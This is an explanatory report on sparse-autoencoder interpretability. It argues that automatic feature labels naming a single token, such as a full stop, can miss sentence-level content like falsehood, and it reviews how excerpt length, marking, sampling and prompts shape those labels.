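# Token-level feature labels that miss what a sentence says

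## What feature labels say and what they can leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a few active features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers turned to SAEs because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, while a single feature often responds to something a person can name. Nobody can read through millions of features by hand, so other language models do most of the naming. One model writes a short description of each feature, called its label, and then the same model or another one tests the label on more text.

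Some labels name only a word or a punctuation mark, and often that fully describes the feature. But a feature can also respond to what a sentence claims while being active on just one unremarkable token in it. A label that names only that token leaves out the most important information about the feature.

### From tokens to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each layer, the model's internal state at each token's position is a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector starts out representing the token alone. According to the common view that Grindrod (2026) summarises in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, attention layers then pass information between positions, while other layers add information of their own. By the middle of the network, the vector at "bank" can differ a good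 deal between a sentence about a river and one about a loan.

An SAE takes such a vector apart. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give a current form of the arithmetic. Call the vector at one token $\mathbf{h}$. The encoder first computes a raw score for every feature in the dictionary:

$$\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(s\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

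The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row per feature, $s$ is a fixed scale, the two $\mathbf{b}$ terms are offsets, and ReLU turns every negative score into zero. A selection rule then keeps the largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves the sparse code:

$$\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{BatchTopK}_K(\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{h}))$$

Here $K$ is the average number of features the rule may keep per token. The rule works over a whole batch, so one token can end up with more than $K$ active features and another with fewer. Finally the decoder rebuilds the original vector from the code:

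$$\widehat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{h}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature in the model's internal space. Wang and colleagues used vectors of 4,096 numbers, a dictionary of 65,536 features and $K = 128$, so about one feature in 500 is active at a typical token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) got sparsity by penalizing the size of activations instead of capping their number. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

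A feature's activation at a token is its entry in $\mathbf{z}$. Each feature therefore has one activation for every token of a text, and a viewer can display these as highlights of varying strength. An activation may reflect information from anywhere earlier in the text rather than the token itself, since the vector at that position can contain both. Training does not determine which it reflects. It rewards an SAE for reconstructing each token's vector with little squared error, and Wang and colleagues point out that this objective rewards capturing details of wording and formatting as well as meaning, which all compete for the same few active features.

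### How a feature gets its label

The practice of having one model describe the parts of another began with neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source pipeline that does the same for SAE features.

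The researchers ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, and listed their activation strengths after each excerpt. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, read the marked excerpts and wrote a label for what they had in common. A scorer model used the label to distinguish active from inactive text, or correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. Labels scored higher when these predictions were more accurate. Writing the labels cost about $200 per million features.

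A 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI on an early version of this pipeline includes examples of the marked excerpts that the explainer receives. In one set, the marks surround "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". These phrases share almost no words, so a description has to go beyond the wording, and "idioms" is a natural choice. If the marks had surrounded the same token each time, the easiest description would have been the token itself.

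The same post discusses a feature that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers many inactive excerpts as well as all the active ones. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". Scoring does not reliably detect labels that are too broad. Paulo and colleagues warn that labels that name the right tokens but not the right contexts can still score high on one of the common tests.

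### Four things a feature might track

Suppose an engineer tells some residents, "The bridge is safe." A feature active somewhere in this sentence might track any of four things.

A feature might track a word, such as "bridge" or "safe", or a topic, such as structures and their upkeep. Templeton and colleagues describe a topic feature that is active on discussions of neuroscience, psychology and related philosophy, whatever those discussions assert.

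A feature might also track a sentence's propositional content, meaning what the sentence claims. Rewording the engineer's sentence as "Nothing is wrong with the bridge" keeps the claim the same, while inserting "not" changes it. A feature for falsehood would instead track whether the claim is false. It would be equally active on false claims about bridges and cheese, and its activation on the engineer's sentence should depend on the state of the bridge, as far as the model has information about it.

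The feature might instead track the speaker's attitude or intent, such as whether the engineer believes the claim, only hopes it is true, or says it to stop people from asking. An honest mistake and a lie can have the same words, topic, claim and truth value, and differ only in the speaker's attitude or intent.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) draws the distinction behind these cases, between concepts, propositions and propositional attitudes. A proposition, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*, is true or false, and on a standard view it is made up of concepts, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, which are neither. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as belief, desire, supposition or a degree of confidence. Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts is not enough to understand an AI system, because the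 concepts *kill* and *humans* might both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Propositions alone are not enough either, since the same proposition could be the system's goal or something it believes.

Chalmers is mainly concerned with the attitudes of the AI system itself. But a feature labeled "deception" could be active because a character in a story is lying, even when the model is not, and the label doesn't distinguish the two cases. Templeton and colleagues make a related point about the deception features they found. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying.

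Chalmers thinks some individual SAE features may correspond to propositions. He mentions a feature that reportedly encodes that some code is unsafe, and he allows that another might encode the model's uncertainty. But he considers SAEs better suited to concepts. No dictionary could hold an entry for every proposition, and the model more plausibly represents *Australia is hot* by combining its representations of *Australia* and *hot*. A log of active concepts would not show how they were combined, because "Australia is hot and Norway is cold" yields the same concepts as "Norway is hot and Australia is cold". This is a good reason not to expect one feature per claim, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a feature could represent a property many claims share, such as being false.

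### The case of "growing"

On another view, features are parts of word meaning, like the basic meanings into which some linguists once hoped to break every word. The model's vector for "king" would be a sum of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and tests it on a sentence from the first paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, where Ishmael speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". In a dictionary for a very small, one-layer model, four features are noticeably active on the token "growing".

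| Feature | Activation, % of maximum | Human label | Gist of the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 | 45.44 | "grow" / "grown" | "grow" and its inflections, more strongly for literal increase |
| 3962 | 15.02 | words predicting me/myself/I (with a question mark) | first-person pronouns and actions, adverbs of passing time |
| 3139 | 12.43 | word endings with "-ing" | verbs ending in "-ing" |
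| 3663 | 8.29 | physical or body-related verbs | physical actions and states involving force or effort |

The four features fit the word as Melville uses it, but the last one's automatic label fits badly because growing grim takes no exertion. Grindrod looked at the excerpts on which this feature is most active and found verbs with a body part as an argument, as in knees that flex or nostrils that flare. So the feature seems to depend on a relation between the verb and another word in the sentence, but the automatic label described only a kind of verb.

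Grindrod does not accept the composition view. For "growing", which he chose because it was an unusually clean case, feature 347 supplies nearly all of the core meaning, and the other features add little beyond grammar and setting. He also denies that good reconstruction is evidence of parts of meaning. If every English word were printed on its own sheet and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable between words, but no column would mean anything.

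Even if the view were right, it would only be a theory of what words mean. The four descriptions don't distinguish Ishmael's sentence from one in which he denies ever growing grim, let alone a sincere report from a joke. The view also explains very little about a token like the full stop, which has no word meaning to divide.

### A feature on the full stop

A feature could be labelled "full stops" even though it is active only on full stops that follow false statements. It would be active at the end of "Paris is the capital of Italy." but not at the end of "Paris is the capital of France.", and it would behave the same way with statements about chemistry and football.

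This case is invented, but an explainer could easily produce such a label. It would receive 40 excerpts on 40 subjects, each with a full stop marked, and the marks would have only the full stop in common. The label correctly names the token on which the feature is active, but leaves out the condition that the statement is false. If one statement in twenty is false, the feature is active on 50 of 1,000 full stops. The label covers those 50 but wrongly predicts activity on the other 950. The label "the word stop" also left out a condition, but that condition was a neighbouring word printed in the excerpt. Here, the explainer cannot find the missing condition by comparing the marked tokens and would have to compare the claims with the facts.

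A full stop is a reasonable place to look for sentence-level content. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the state at the final full stop to represent the whole sentence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that its slower-changing features are more often active at punctuation, and adds that "where a feature activates does not tell us what its state encodes".

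The closest real example of the imagined feature may be one that Templeton and colleagues found for addition in computer code. It is active at the end of any function definition that adds numbers. When they defined a function called "bar" that contained no plus sign but called another function that adds, the feature was active on "bar", and it was inactive when "bar" called a function that multiplies. A label that named only the closing characters of a definition would miss the connection to addition. The case shows that activity at the end of a stretch of text can depend on what the whole stretch means, but it does not establish that falsehood features exist, because what a function does is different from whether a statement is true.

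### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A label can mistakenly describe a token when the feature tracks meaning. Templeton and colleagues could easily have made this error with a feature that was active on "rihgt", a misspelt variable name in a short Python program. The label "misspellings of right" would have fitted that excerpt. But when they tested other text, the feature was also active on the same bug in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, which involves no misspelling. It was not active on the same misspelling in English walking directions. They concluded that the feature responds to a broad range of errors in code.

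The opposite error is to give a high-level label to a feature that only tracks a token. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with features for backtracking, which means dropping one plan for another during reasoning. "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait", a typical cue word for backtracking, but doesn't backtrack. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" backtracks without the cue word. A feature that is active on the first sentence and inactive on the second detects the word "wait", even if it is labeled "backtracking".

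The first error is the main concern with token labels, but someone correcting it can make the second by replacing "full stops" with "false statements" on the strength of a few striking excerpts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives reason to take that risk seriously. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of its top-ranked candidates for reasoning features drew more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens. However, this measure alone cannot show that a feature is only a token detector. The imagined falsehood feature draws all of its activation from a single token, so it would look like the purest token detector in the sample.

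Wang and colleagues provide a rough base rate for high-level features. They randomly sampled 1,000 features from an ordinary token-level SAE and examined ten excerpts that strongly activated each one, all from different documents. A feature passed if at least six of the ten shared a stable concept or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, could explain. Only 17.2% passed. Some of the failures may have no clear pattern, and a judge who accepted "ends in a full stop" as an explanation would have failed the falsehood feature too, so 17.2% could be an underestimate. Still, if nothing else is known about a feature, it probably doesn't represent a high-level concept.

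## Why a feature that fires on one token can carry a sentence's meaning

Every full stop enters a language model as the same token, so if a feature is active on some full stops and not on others, something else in the text must make the difference. In a model that generates one token at a time, it must be something earlier in the text, because causal attention stops the model from using later tokens when it processes the full stop.

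### What can reach the full stop

Take the sentence "Paris is the capital of Italy." and suppose that each word is one token, so that the full stop is the seventh. To pass information between positions, attention first computes three vectors from the state at every position: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position $t$ with the keys of all tokens up to and including $t$, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

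$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad i \le t$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the state at $t$:

$$\mathbf{h}_t \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_t + W_O \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

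Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and the sums in every head stop at $t$. They stop there because the model is trained to predict the next token, which would be trivial if it could see later tokens.

So the state at "Paris" contains nothing about Italy and would be the same if the sentence went on to say France. At "Italy" all six words are available, but the sentence could still continue with "'s oldest rival", which would make it a different claim. The full stop rules that out, so it is the first position where the model has the whole sentence.

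A labeller can therefore use the position of an activation to rule out some explanations of a feature, but not to establish what the feature encodes. A feature active on "Paris" cannot be responding to the falsehood of this sentence, because the word that makes it false has not yet appeared. A feature active on the full stop might be responding to the falsehood, the word "Italy", the sentence's length, or just the full stop.

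Causal attention allows the state at a full stop to hold information about the sentence, but does not require it. A model could store almost nothing there, and later tokens could attend to the sentence's words directly. Experiments are needed to show whether models store anything at the full stop.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Some of the earliest detailed evidence comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023), which tested a small open model, Pythia-2.8b, on short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The right continuation, "excited" or "nervous", depends on whether John loves or hates parties. The attention heads that fetched this information attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties," and less to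 the words of the phrase.

To measure how much the commas mattered, the researchers used activation patching, which means saving internal values from a run on one text and inserting some of them into a run on another. The two texts had "loves" and "hates" swapped. The researchers also froze the attention weights so that the model could not shift attention to other tokens. Patching the whole phrases, commas included, reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong words by 75%. Patching only the two commas, which have no sentiment of their own, reduced it by 37%, about as much as patching only the words before them (38%).

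The model relied more on punctuation over longer distances. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text about hats and bicycle rides after each preference, then compared the effects of patching the full stops and patching the phrases before them. With nothing inserted, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The results come from one template and one model, and the researchers call them a first step, but they fit the idea that the model makes a summary and later uses it in place of the original words.

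The effect also appeared in real film reviews, though its size depends on the measure. The researchers selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction (the line in the model's internal space along which positive and negative text differ) from every token lowered accuracy to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop. But the score gap fell by 71% when they removed the direction everywhere and by only 18% when they removed it at commas, about a quarter as much.

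### Truth at the end of a statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to find where a model stores information about whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two worked examples of statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the last statement true. They saved the model's states from the Toronto prompt, inserted them into the Chicago run one position and layer at a time, and measured how far each one moved the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE.

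Three groups of states had a large effect when patched. The first was over the name of the city, as expected, since that is the only word that differs between the prompts. The second directly encoded the model's answer. The third was over the last word of the statement, "Canada", and its full stop, which are the same in both prompts. Patching the full stop replaces one full stop with another, so it can change the answer only if the state there contains information from the earlier words.

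Marks and Tegmark proposed that this something was the truth of the statement. The patching result alone doesn't prove it, because the full stop might just carry the name "Toronto" forward for a later layer to check against "Canada". But they also shifted these states along directions that separate true statements from false ones. The best of these directions moved the model most of the way from one answer to the other on statements about Spanish vocabulary, which a stored city name would not explain.

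The full stop is a better reading position (the token at which a test records an activation) than the last word, because it is the same token in every statement. When the researchers plotted states from the last word, statements sometimes clustered by the word itself, with those ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or not. However, a test that reads only the full stop could miss content that has already formed a token earlier. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) finds that some changes in the geometry of a model's states are concentrated at the last word, while the largest change from one token's state to the next comes immediately afterwards.

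*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained only to predict text would work out whether a finished sentence was true. The researchers trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so knowing that one statement was false helped to predict the next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false. The researchers found a similar pattern in pretrained models, but they present their explanation as one possibility.

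### Removing everything except the punctuation

If models collect information at punctuation marks, the preceding text should be recoverable from their states at those marks. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a copy of a model to reconstruct the text before a token using only the original model's states at that token. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst.

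They also deleted punctuation from the input. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on BABILong-4k, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts. These losses are small, and deleting punctuation also removes information about where sentences end, so they are weak evidence that the model stores anything at the punctuation tokens.

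In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) changed models' internal states without changing the text. They fine-tuned three small models to answer True, False or Unknown to puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer in turn, they set the states of all tokens except full stops and question marks to zero. If the model still answered well, punctuation was sufficient at that layer. They also set only the punctuation states to zero, and if the model then failed, punctuation was necessary at that layer.

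In a separate test, they replaced the model's state at the first full stop, after "Dave is nice", with its state at the full stop after "Ben is purple" in another prompt. They then asked the model whether Ben is purple and counted how often it answered as if it had read the other prompt.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is also necessary | Effect of swapping the first full stop |
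|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 | largest at layer 4 |
| DeepSeek (1.3B) | first and last | 1 of 24 | about 60% at layer 4, about 20% at others |
| Gemma (2B) | 12, 15 and 17 | none | negligible |

The GPT-2 result is clear, but it is weaker evidence about full stops than it first appears. When Chauhan and colleagues separated the two punctuation marks, the question mark alone was enough in all five of the late layers. The question mark comes after the facts, the rules and the question, so a model would have to gather its answer around there anyway. The early layers provide better evidence for full stops, which were necessary in layers 0 to 4. Swapping the first full stop had its largest effect at layer 4, and by then swapping the words of the first sentence had lost most of its effect. DeepSeek showed a similar shift at layer 4. The researchers suggest that the sentence's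 information moves to its full stop over these layers.

Zeroing is also crude. At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when only the question mark was kept, but badly when everything except the full stops was kept, even though this left it far more information. The researchers think that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. Put another way, a model with most of its states set to zero is in a situation that didn't occur in training, and its failures are hard to interpret.

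Nobody has a good explanation for Gemma. The researchers mention its context length and its training on another model's outputs, but in their own comparison DeepSeek has a longer context than Gemma, so context length doesn't fit. The effect of model size is also unclear. Marks and Tegmark noted that the largest LLaMA-2 model gathered information at the ends of statements in a more context-dependent way than the smaller ones. A labeller should therefore check whether full stops hold sentence-level information in the particular model and layer, rather than assume it from results on GPT-2.

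### Reading a sentence back from its full stop

The broadest evidence so far comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, who treat the state at a full stop as an encoding of the sentence before it. They saved this state at five depths in each of seven models, including Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and GPT-OSS-20b. For each model and depth, they trained a small decoder to write out the sentence from that one vector, and counted the output as correct only if every word matched.

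The decoders were perfect on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" for every model at every depth. On longer ones, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer," they typically got more than half exactly right. They needed more than a list of the words present, because the test set also included sentences with the same nouns swapped.

The researchers could also edit the vector by subtracting their estimate of one noun in its role and adding their estimate of another noun in the same role. The decoder then usually wrote out the sentence with the second noun in place of the first.

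McCoy and colleagues point out that because the decoder was new, its success shows that the information is present at the full stop, but not that the language model uses it. In a further experiment, they edited GPT-OSS's states while the model itself did tasks such as turning active sentences into passive ones, and it behaved as intended about 90% of the time. But those edits covered many tokens. When the researchers changed a word's role by editing only the target tokens, performance dropped substantially, so the full stop is not the only place that holds the sentence's structure.

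The other limit, which matters more for labels, is that recovering a sentence's wording doesn't show that the model has worked out its meaning. For the longer sentences, a description based on word order matched the full-stop states better than one based on grammar, which suggests that the states mostly record which word came where. That record is enough to work out what the sentence claims, but the model may not have done so at that point. The experiments on sentiment and truth are more informative here because they tested for a property of the sentence rather than its words.

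### From the state to a single feature

These experiments tested the whole state at a token, or a direction within it that the researchers had deliberately looked for, and none of them used SAE features. **Information in the state may not be carried by any single feature.** An SAE might give the information its own feature, spread it over dozens of weakly related features, or lose it in the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A decoder that reads the whole vector would recover the information in all three cases.

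McCoy and colleagues' account of how a state represents a sentence makes the gap concrete. They approximate the state with a sum over its words:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx W\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i\Big) + \mathbf{b}$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ stands for a word, such as "spy", and $\mathbf{r}_i$ for its role, such as subject. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which ties the word to its role. The roles record how the concepts are combined, which Chalmers found missing from a log of active concepts.

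A dictionary could also record roles, with features such as "spy as subject". The simple sentences used 80 nouns and 16 verbs, so 176 features (80 subjects, 16 verbs and 80 objects) would cover all 101,120 sentences with two different nouns. But none of these features would represent the claim that the spy helped the poet. The researchers doubt that models store even these word-role pairs as separate units, because their approximation also worked for pairs they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as a subject.

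Like Chalmers's argument, this counts against a separate feature for each claim, but not against a feature for a property that many claims share. In the experiments on sentiment and truth, single directions captured much of such a property. But a direction that researchers find by comparing positive with negative text may not be an entry in an SAE's dictionary. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction would split into several more specific features.

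### Five features with one label

In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) labelled 36,864 SAE features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open model. For each feature, they gave GPT5-mini the 16 excerpts with the strongest activations, marked the active token with double angle brackets, and asked for a short description. Their appendix lists 17 features in a punctuation group, and five of the labels are almost the same.

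| Feature | Gist of the label |
|---|---|
| 3618 | the sentence-final full stop |
| 4451 | sentence-final periods, in declarative sentences |
| 12378 | sentence-ending full stops, and tokens tied to them, such as a digit after a decimal point |
| 13631 | sentence-final periods, before the next sentence |
| 15331 | sentence-final punctuation, the period or full stop |

If these labels were complete, all five features would be active on nearly every full stop. That would be strange, because SAE training keeps the number of active features small, and one feature could mark every full stop. It seems more likely that each feature is active on a different subset of full stops. Which features are active might depend on the token before the full stop (such as a bracket or a number), the length of the sentence, the kind of text, or the sentence's meaning. Alternatively, the SAE might have learned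 some redundant features.

The label of a sixth feature, 27755, describes full stops, especially those before a continuation such as "This is because" or "In addition". With causal attention, the feature can't respond to those words, because they come after the full stop. It must respond to something earlier that makes such a continuation likely. That could be style, or it could be that the sentence has just made a claim that needs a reason, which is the kind of content a token label leaves out.

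It would be easy to check whether these features are all active on the same full stops. One could run SmolLM2 over a few thousand sentences and record the features' activations at every full stop. If they are active on different full stops, the next step would be to compare the sentences that activate one feature with those that activate another.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler did not test this. Their tool for exploring large sets of features maps them by how similar their labels are, not by where they are active. The labels are not always reliable enough for this. At least ten in the same appendix describe tokens in double angle brackets, probably in many cases because GPT5-mini mistook the marks around the active token for part of the text. The researchers suggest using label similarity to filter out duplicated concepts, but doing so with the five full-stop features could discard real differences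 before anyone had looked for them.

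## Checking how the label was written

An explainer can only describe the text researchers give it. GPT5-mini may have given the five full-stop features in SmolLM2 nearly the same label because of how the excerpts were presented, not because the features are alike. Before testing a token label on new text, it helps to know how long the excerpts were, how they showed the active tokens, which excerpts the researchers chose, and what they asked the explainer to do. Any of these can make "full stop" the best label the explainer could have written.

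Where a label is published doesn't show how it was written. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their labels, has labels from more than one procedure. Paulo and colleagues released labels for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 features together with the site, and their pipeline draws excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the site's Gemma 3 labels, which an explainer had inferred from the strongest excerpts alone. Knowing which software was used isn't enough either. The documentation for Delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released, includes a sample configuration with 40 excerpts of 32 tokens from ten bands of activation strength, but users can change the number, length and sampling of the excerpts.

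### How much text the explainer saw

The two lengths to look up are the length of the passage the model read and the length of the excerpt the explainer saw. When OpenAI labelled GPT-2's neurons in 2023, the two were the same. GPT-2 read excerpts of 64 tokens, and GPT-4 saw the five excerpts with the strongest activations for each neuron, so whatever activated the neuron was in the text GPT-4 saw. Paulo and colleagues ran their models on passages of 256 tokens but showed the explainer only 32 of them. A feature could respond to something in the other 224 tokens, which the explainer didn't see.

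Paulo and colleagues think 32-token excerpts are enough to explain most features, but they expect their pipeline to do badly on features active over longer contexts, which they leave for future work. With longer excerpts, they would have had to show the explainer fewer examples or pay for a more powerful model.

Paulo and colleagues' counts suggest that some features need a lot of context. In one Gemma 2 dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% were never active in 10 million tokens when the model read 256 tokens at a time. That share fell to 5% when the model read 1,024 tokens at a time, the length used to train the SAE. The paper doesn't report what the additional active features respond to, so they may not represent claims.

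To see what a short window can hide, take this passage about a day trip to an island:

> The last ferry home leaves at six. Most visitors spend the morning on the north beach, where there is a small café, and walk up to the lighthouse after lunch. The path is steep and has very little shade, so the tourist office recommends taking a sun hat and plenty of water. You can still catch a ferry home at eight.

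The final sentence is false because the last ferry leaves at six. Suppose the imagined falsehood feature is active on that sentence's full stop. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, this full stop comes 60 tokens after the one that ends the first sentence. A 32-token excerpt ending at the final full stop would begin at "is steep and has very little shade", so it would show the explainer a marked full stop after an ordinary remark about a ferry.

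If the first sentence said "eight" instead of "six", the last sentence would be true and the feature should be inactive, but the 32-token excerpt would be the same. No explainer could write a label from that excerpt that separates the two cases. With "Paris is the capital of Italy." an explainer could at least have found the pattern by checking the facts. Even a 64-token excerpt would begin at "leaves at six" and omit that this was the last ferry home.

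The active token's position in the window also matters, because with causal attention later text cannot have caused the activation. Paulo and colleagues allow active tokens anywhere in the 32-token excerpt. If positions were evenly spread, a quarter of the excerpts would have fewer than eight tokens before the active one, which is barely enough for the sentence about Paris. Meng and colleagues, who checked existing labels against excerpts, used up to 18 tokens on either side of the strongest activation, so about half of each excerpt was text that came after it.

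Paulo and colleagues also tried different excerpt lengths and found no significant change in their labels' scores. This is weak evidence that short windows are harmless, because they compared median scores over a test set of more than 500 features, and the median would hardly change if a few per cent of those features depended on distant text.

Short windows save money, but the saving matters much less for one label than for a million. The figure of $200 per million features works out at a fiftieth of a cent each. Forty full passages of 256 tokens contain 10,240 tokens, eight times as many as 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. If the cost rose in proportion, a label would still cost less than a fifth of a cent. Stronger explainers cost more: in July 2024, EleutherAI estimated $3,400 per million labels with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against $160 with GPT-4o mini. But even eight times the Claude price is under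 three cents per feature, so someone deciding whether to trust a particular label can afford to have it rewritten from the full passages.

### How the excerpts show the active tokens

Marks show the explainer where a feature is active, but they can also give it the wrong idea of what the feature is about.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 each excerpt as a list, with one token and its activation on each line. EleutherAI replaced the list with ordinary text and put double angle brackets around the active tokens. Paulo and colleagues kept this format. It is probably better for sentence-level features, since a claim is easier to follow in a sentence than in a column of tokens and numbers.

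However, their prompt undoes some of this. It calls the marked tokens "special words" and describes the activation strengths listed after each excerpt as showing how important each token is. This is misleading for the falsehood feature, because an explainer that took the prompt literally would treat the words before the full stop as background.

The strengths seem to matter little. When Paulo and colleagues left them out, the median score fell from 0.76 to 0.75 on fuzzing, where a scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked, and from 0.74 to 0.73 on detection, where it judges whole excerpts. They kept the marks in that test, so it doesn't show what would happen without them.

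Some researchers mark only the stronger activations, which can make a feature look more like a token detector than it is. Meng and colleagues marked tokens that reached at least 60% of the highest activation in the excerpt. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on the full stop after "Paris is the capital of Italy" and at 5 on "Italy". At a 60% threshold, "Italy" would be unmarked, although it is the word that makes the sentence false. If both tokens were marked, an explainer would have some reason to consider the whole sentence. A threshold is useful for features that are active on nearly every token, which is why EleutherAI offered one as an option. But a labeller should also look at the activations below it.

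### Which excerpts the explainer saw

Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only excerpts where the feature was active. For the falsehood feature, this leaves out every full stop after a true statement, so the explainer gets no evidence against the label "full stops".

The choice of active excerpts also matters. OpenAI used the five strongest, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler used the 16 strongest. Paulo and colleagues compared this approach with sampling across the range of strengths. The strongest excerpts gave shorter, more specific labels, which described those excerpts accurately but often failed on weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range gave labels that covered more, but some were too broad to be informative. The wider samples did slightly better, with median scores of 0.77 against 0.73 on fuzzing and 0.74 against 0.72 on detection. Random labels scored 0.51 on both.

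For a single feature, the difference can be much larger, as in two examples from Paulo and colleagues.

| Feature | Excerpts | Gist of the label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | strongest | the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | whole range | buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
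| Food | strongest | descriptions of food, often leftovers, and of eating or storing it | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | whole range | tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In the first case, the strongest excerpts made the feature look more abstract than it was. A television series about a vampire slayer has nothing to do with separating or protecting things, so the feature seems to respond to the letters "buff" at least some of the time. In the second case, the wider sample led to the error this report is mainly about, as the explainer described the grammar around the active tokens when the feature was for food.

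EleutherAI suggests this happens partly because weak activations tend to be less related to what the feature represents. If 40 excerpts come equally from ten bands of activation strength, only four come from the strongest band. Suppose the falsehood feature is strongly active after plain falsehoods but also weakly active on many ordinary full stops. A sample from all ten bands would then be mostly ordinary full stops, and the few false statements would look like noise. The strongest 40 excerpts might all be false statements, which would give a careful explainer a much better chance of finding the pattern.

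A label written from only the strongest excerpts could claim too much, as with "buffer", so a better check is to get one label from each kind of sample. If one label is only about punctuation and the other includes something about the sentences, somebody should read the excerpts band by band to see where the pattern stops.

### What the prompt asked for

Paulo and colleagues prompt the explainer for a short description of what the examples have in common. Their prompt discourages lists of important tokens and allows the explainer to ignore uninformative examples. The label "Full stops" follows these instructions. The prompt doesn't mention claims, truth or the speaker's intent, or suggest that earlier text might cause an activation.

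Paulo and colleagues also tried a longer version that has the explainer reason in steps. It first lists a few marked words and looks for a pattern in them. Only then does it look for more general features, which may concern the surrounding words or the full sentence. This did not raise the scores, and EleutherAI found that similar reasoning made labels vaguer. The worked example in the longer prompt shows how that can happen. Its three excerpts contain idioms such as "over the moon". After looking for further similarities, the explainer settles on idioms in text that conveys positive sentiment. Three excerpts are very thin evidence for the part about sentiment. **Asking for sentence-level content can produce it whether or not the feature responds to it.**

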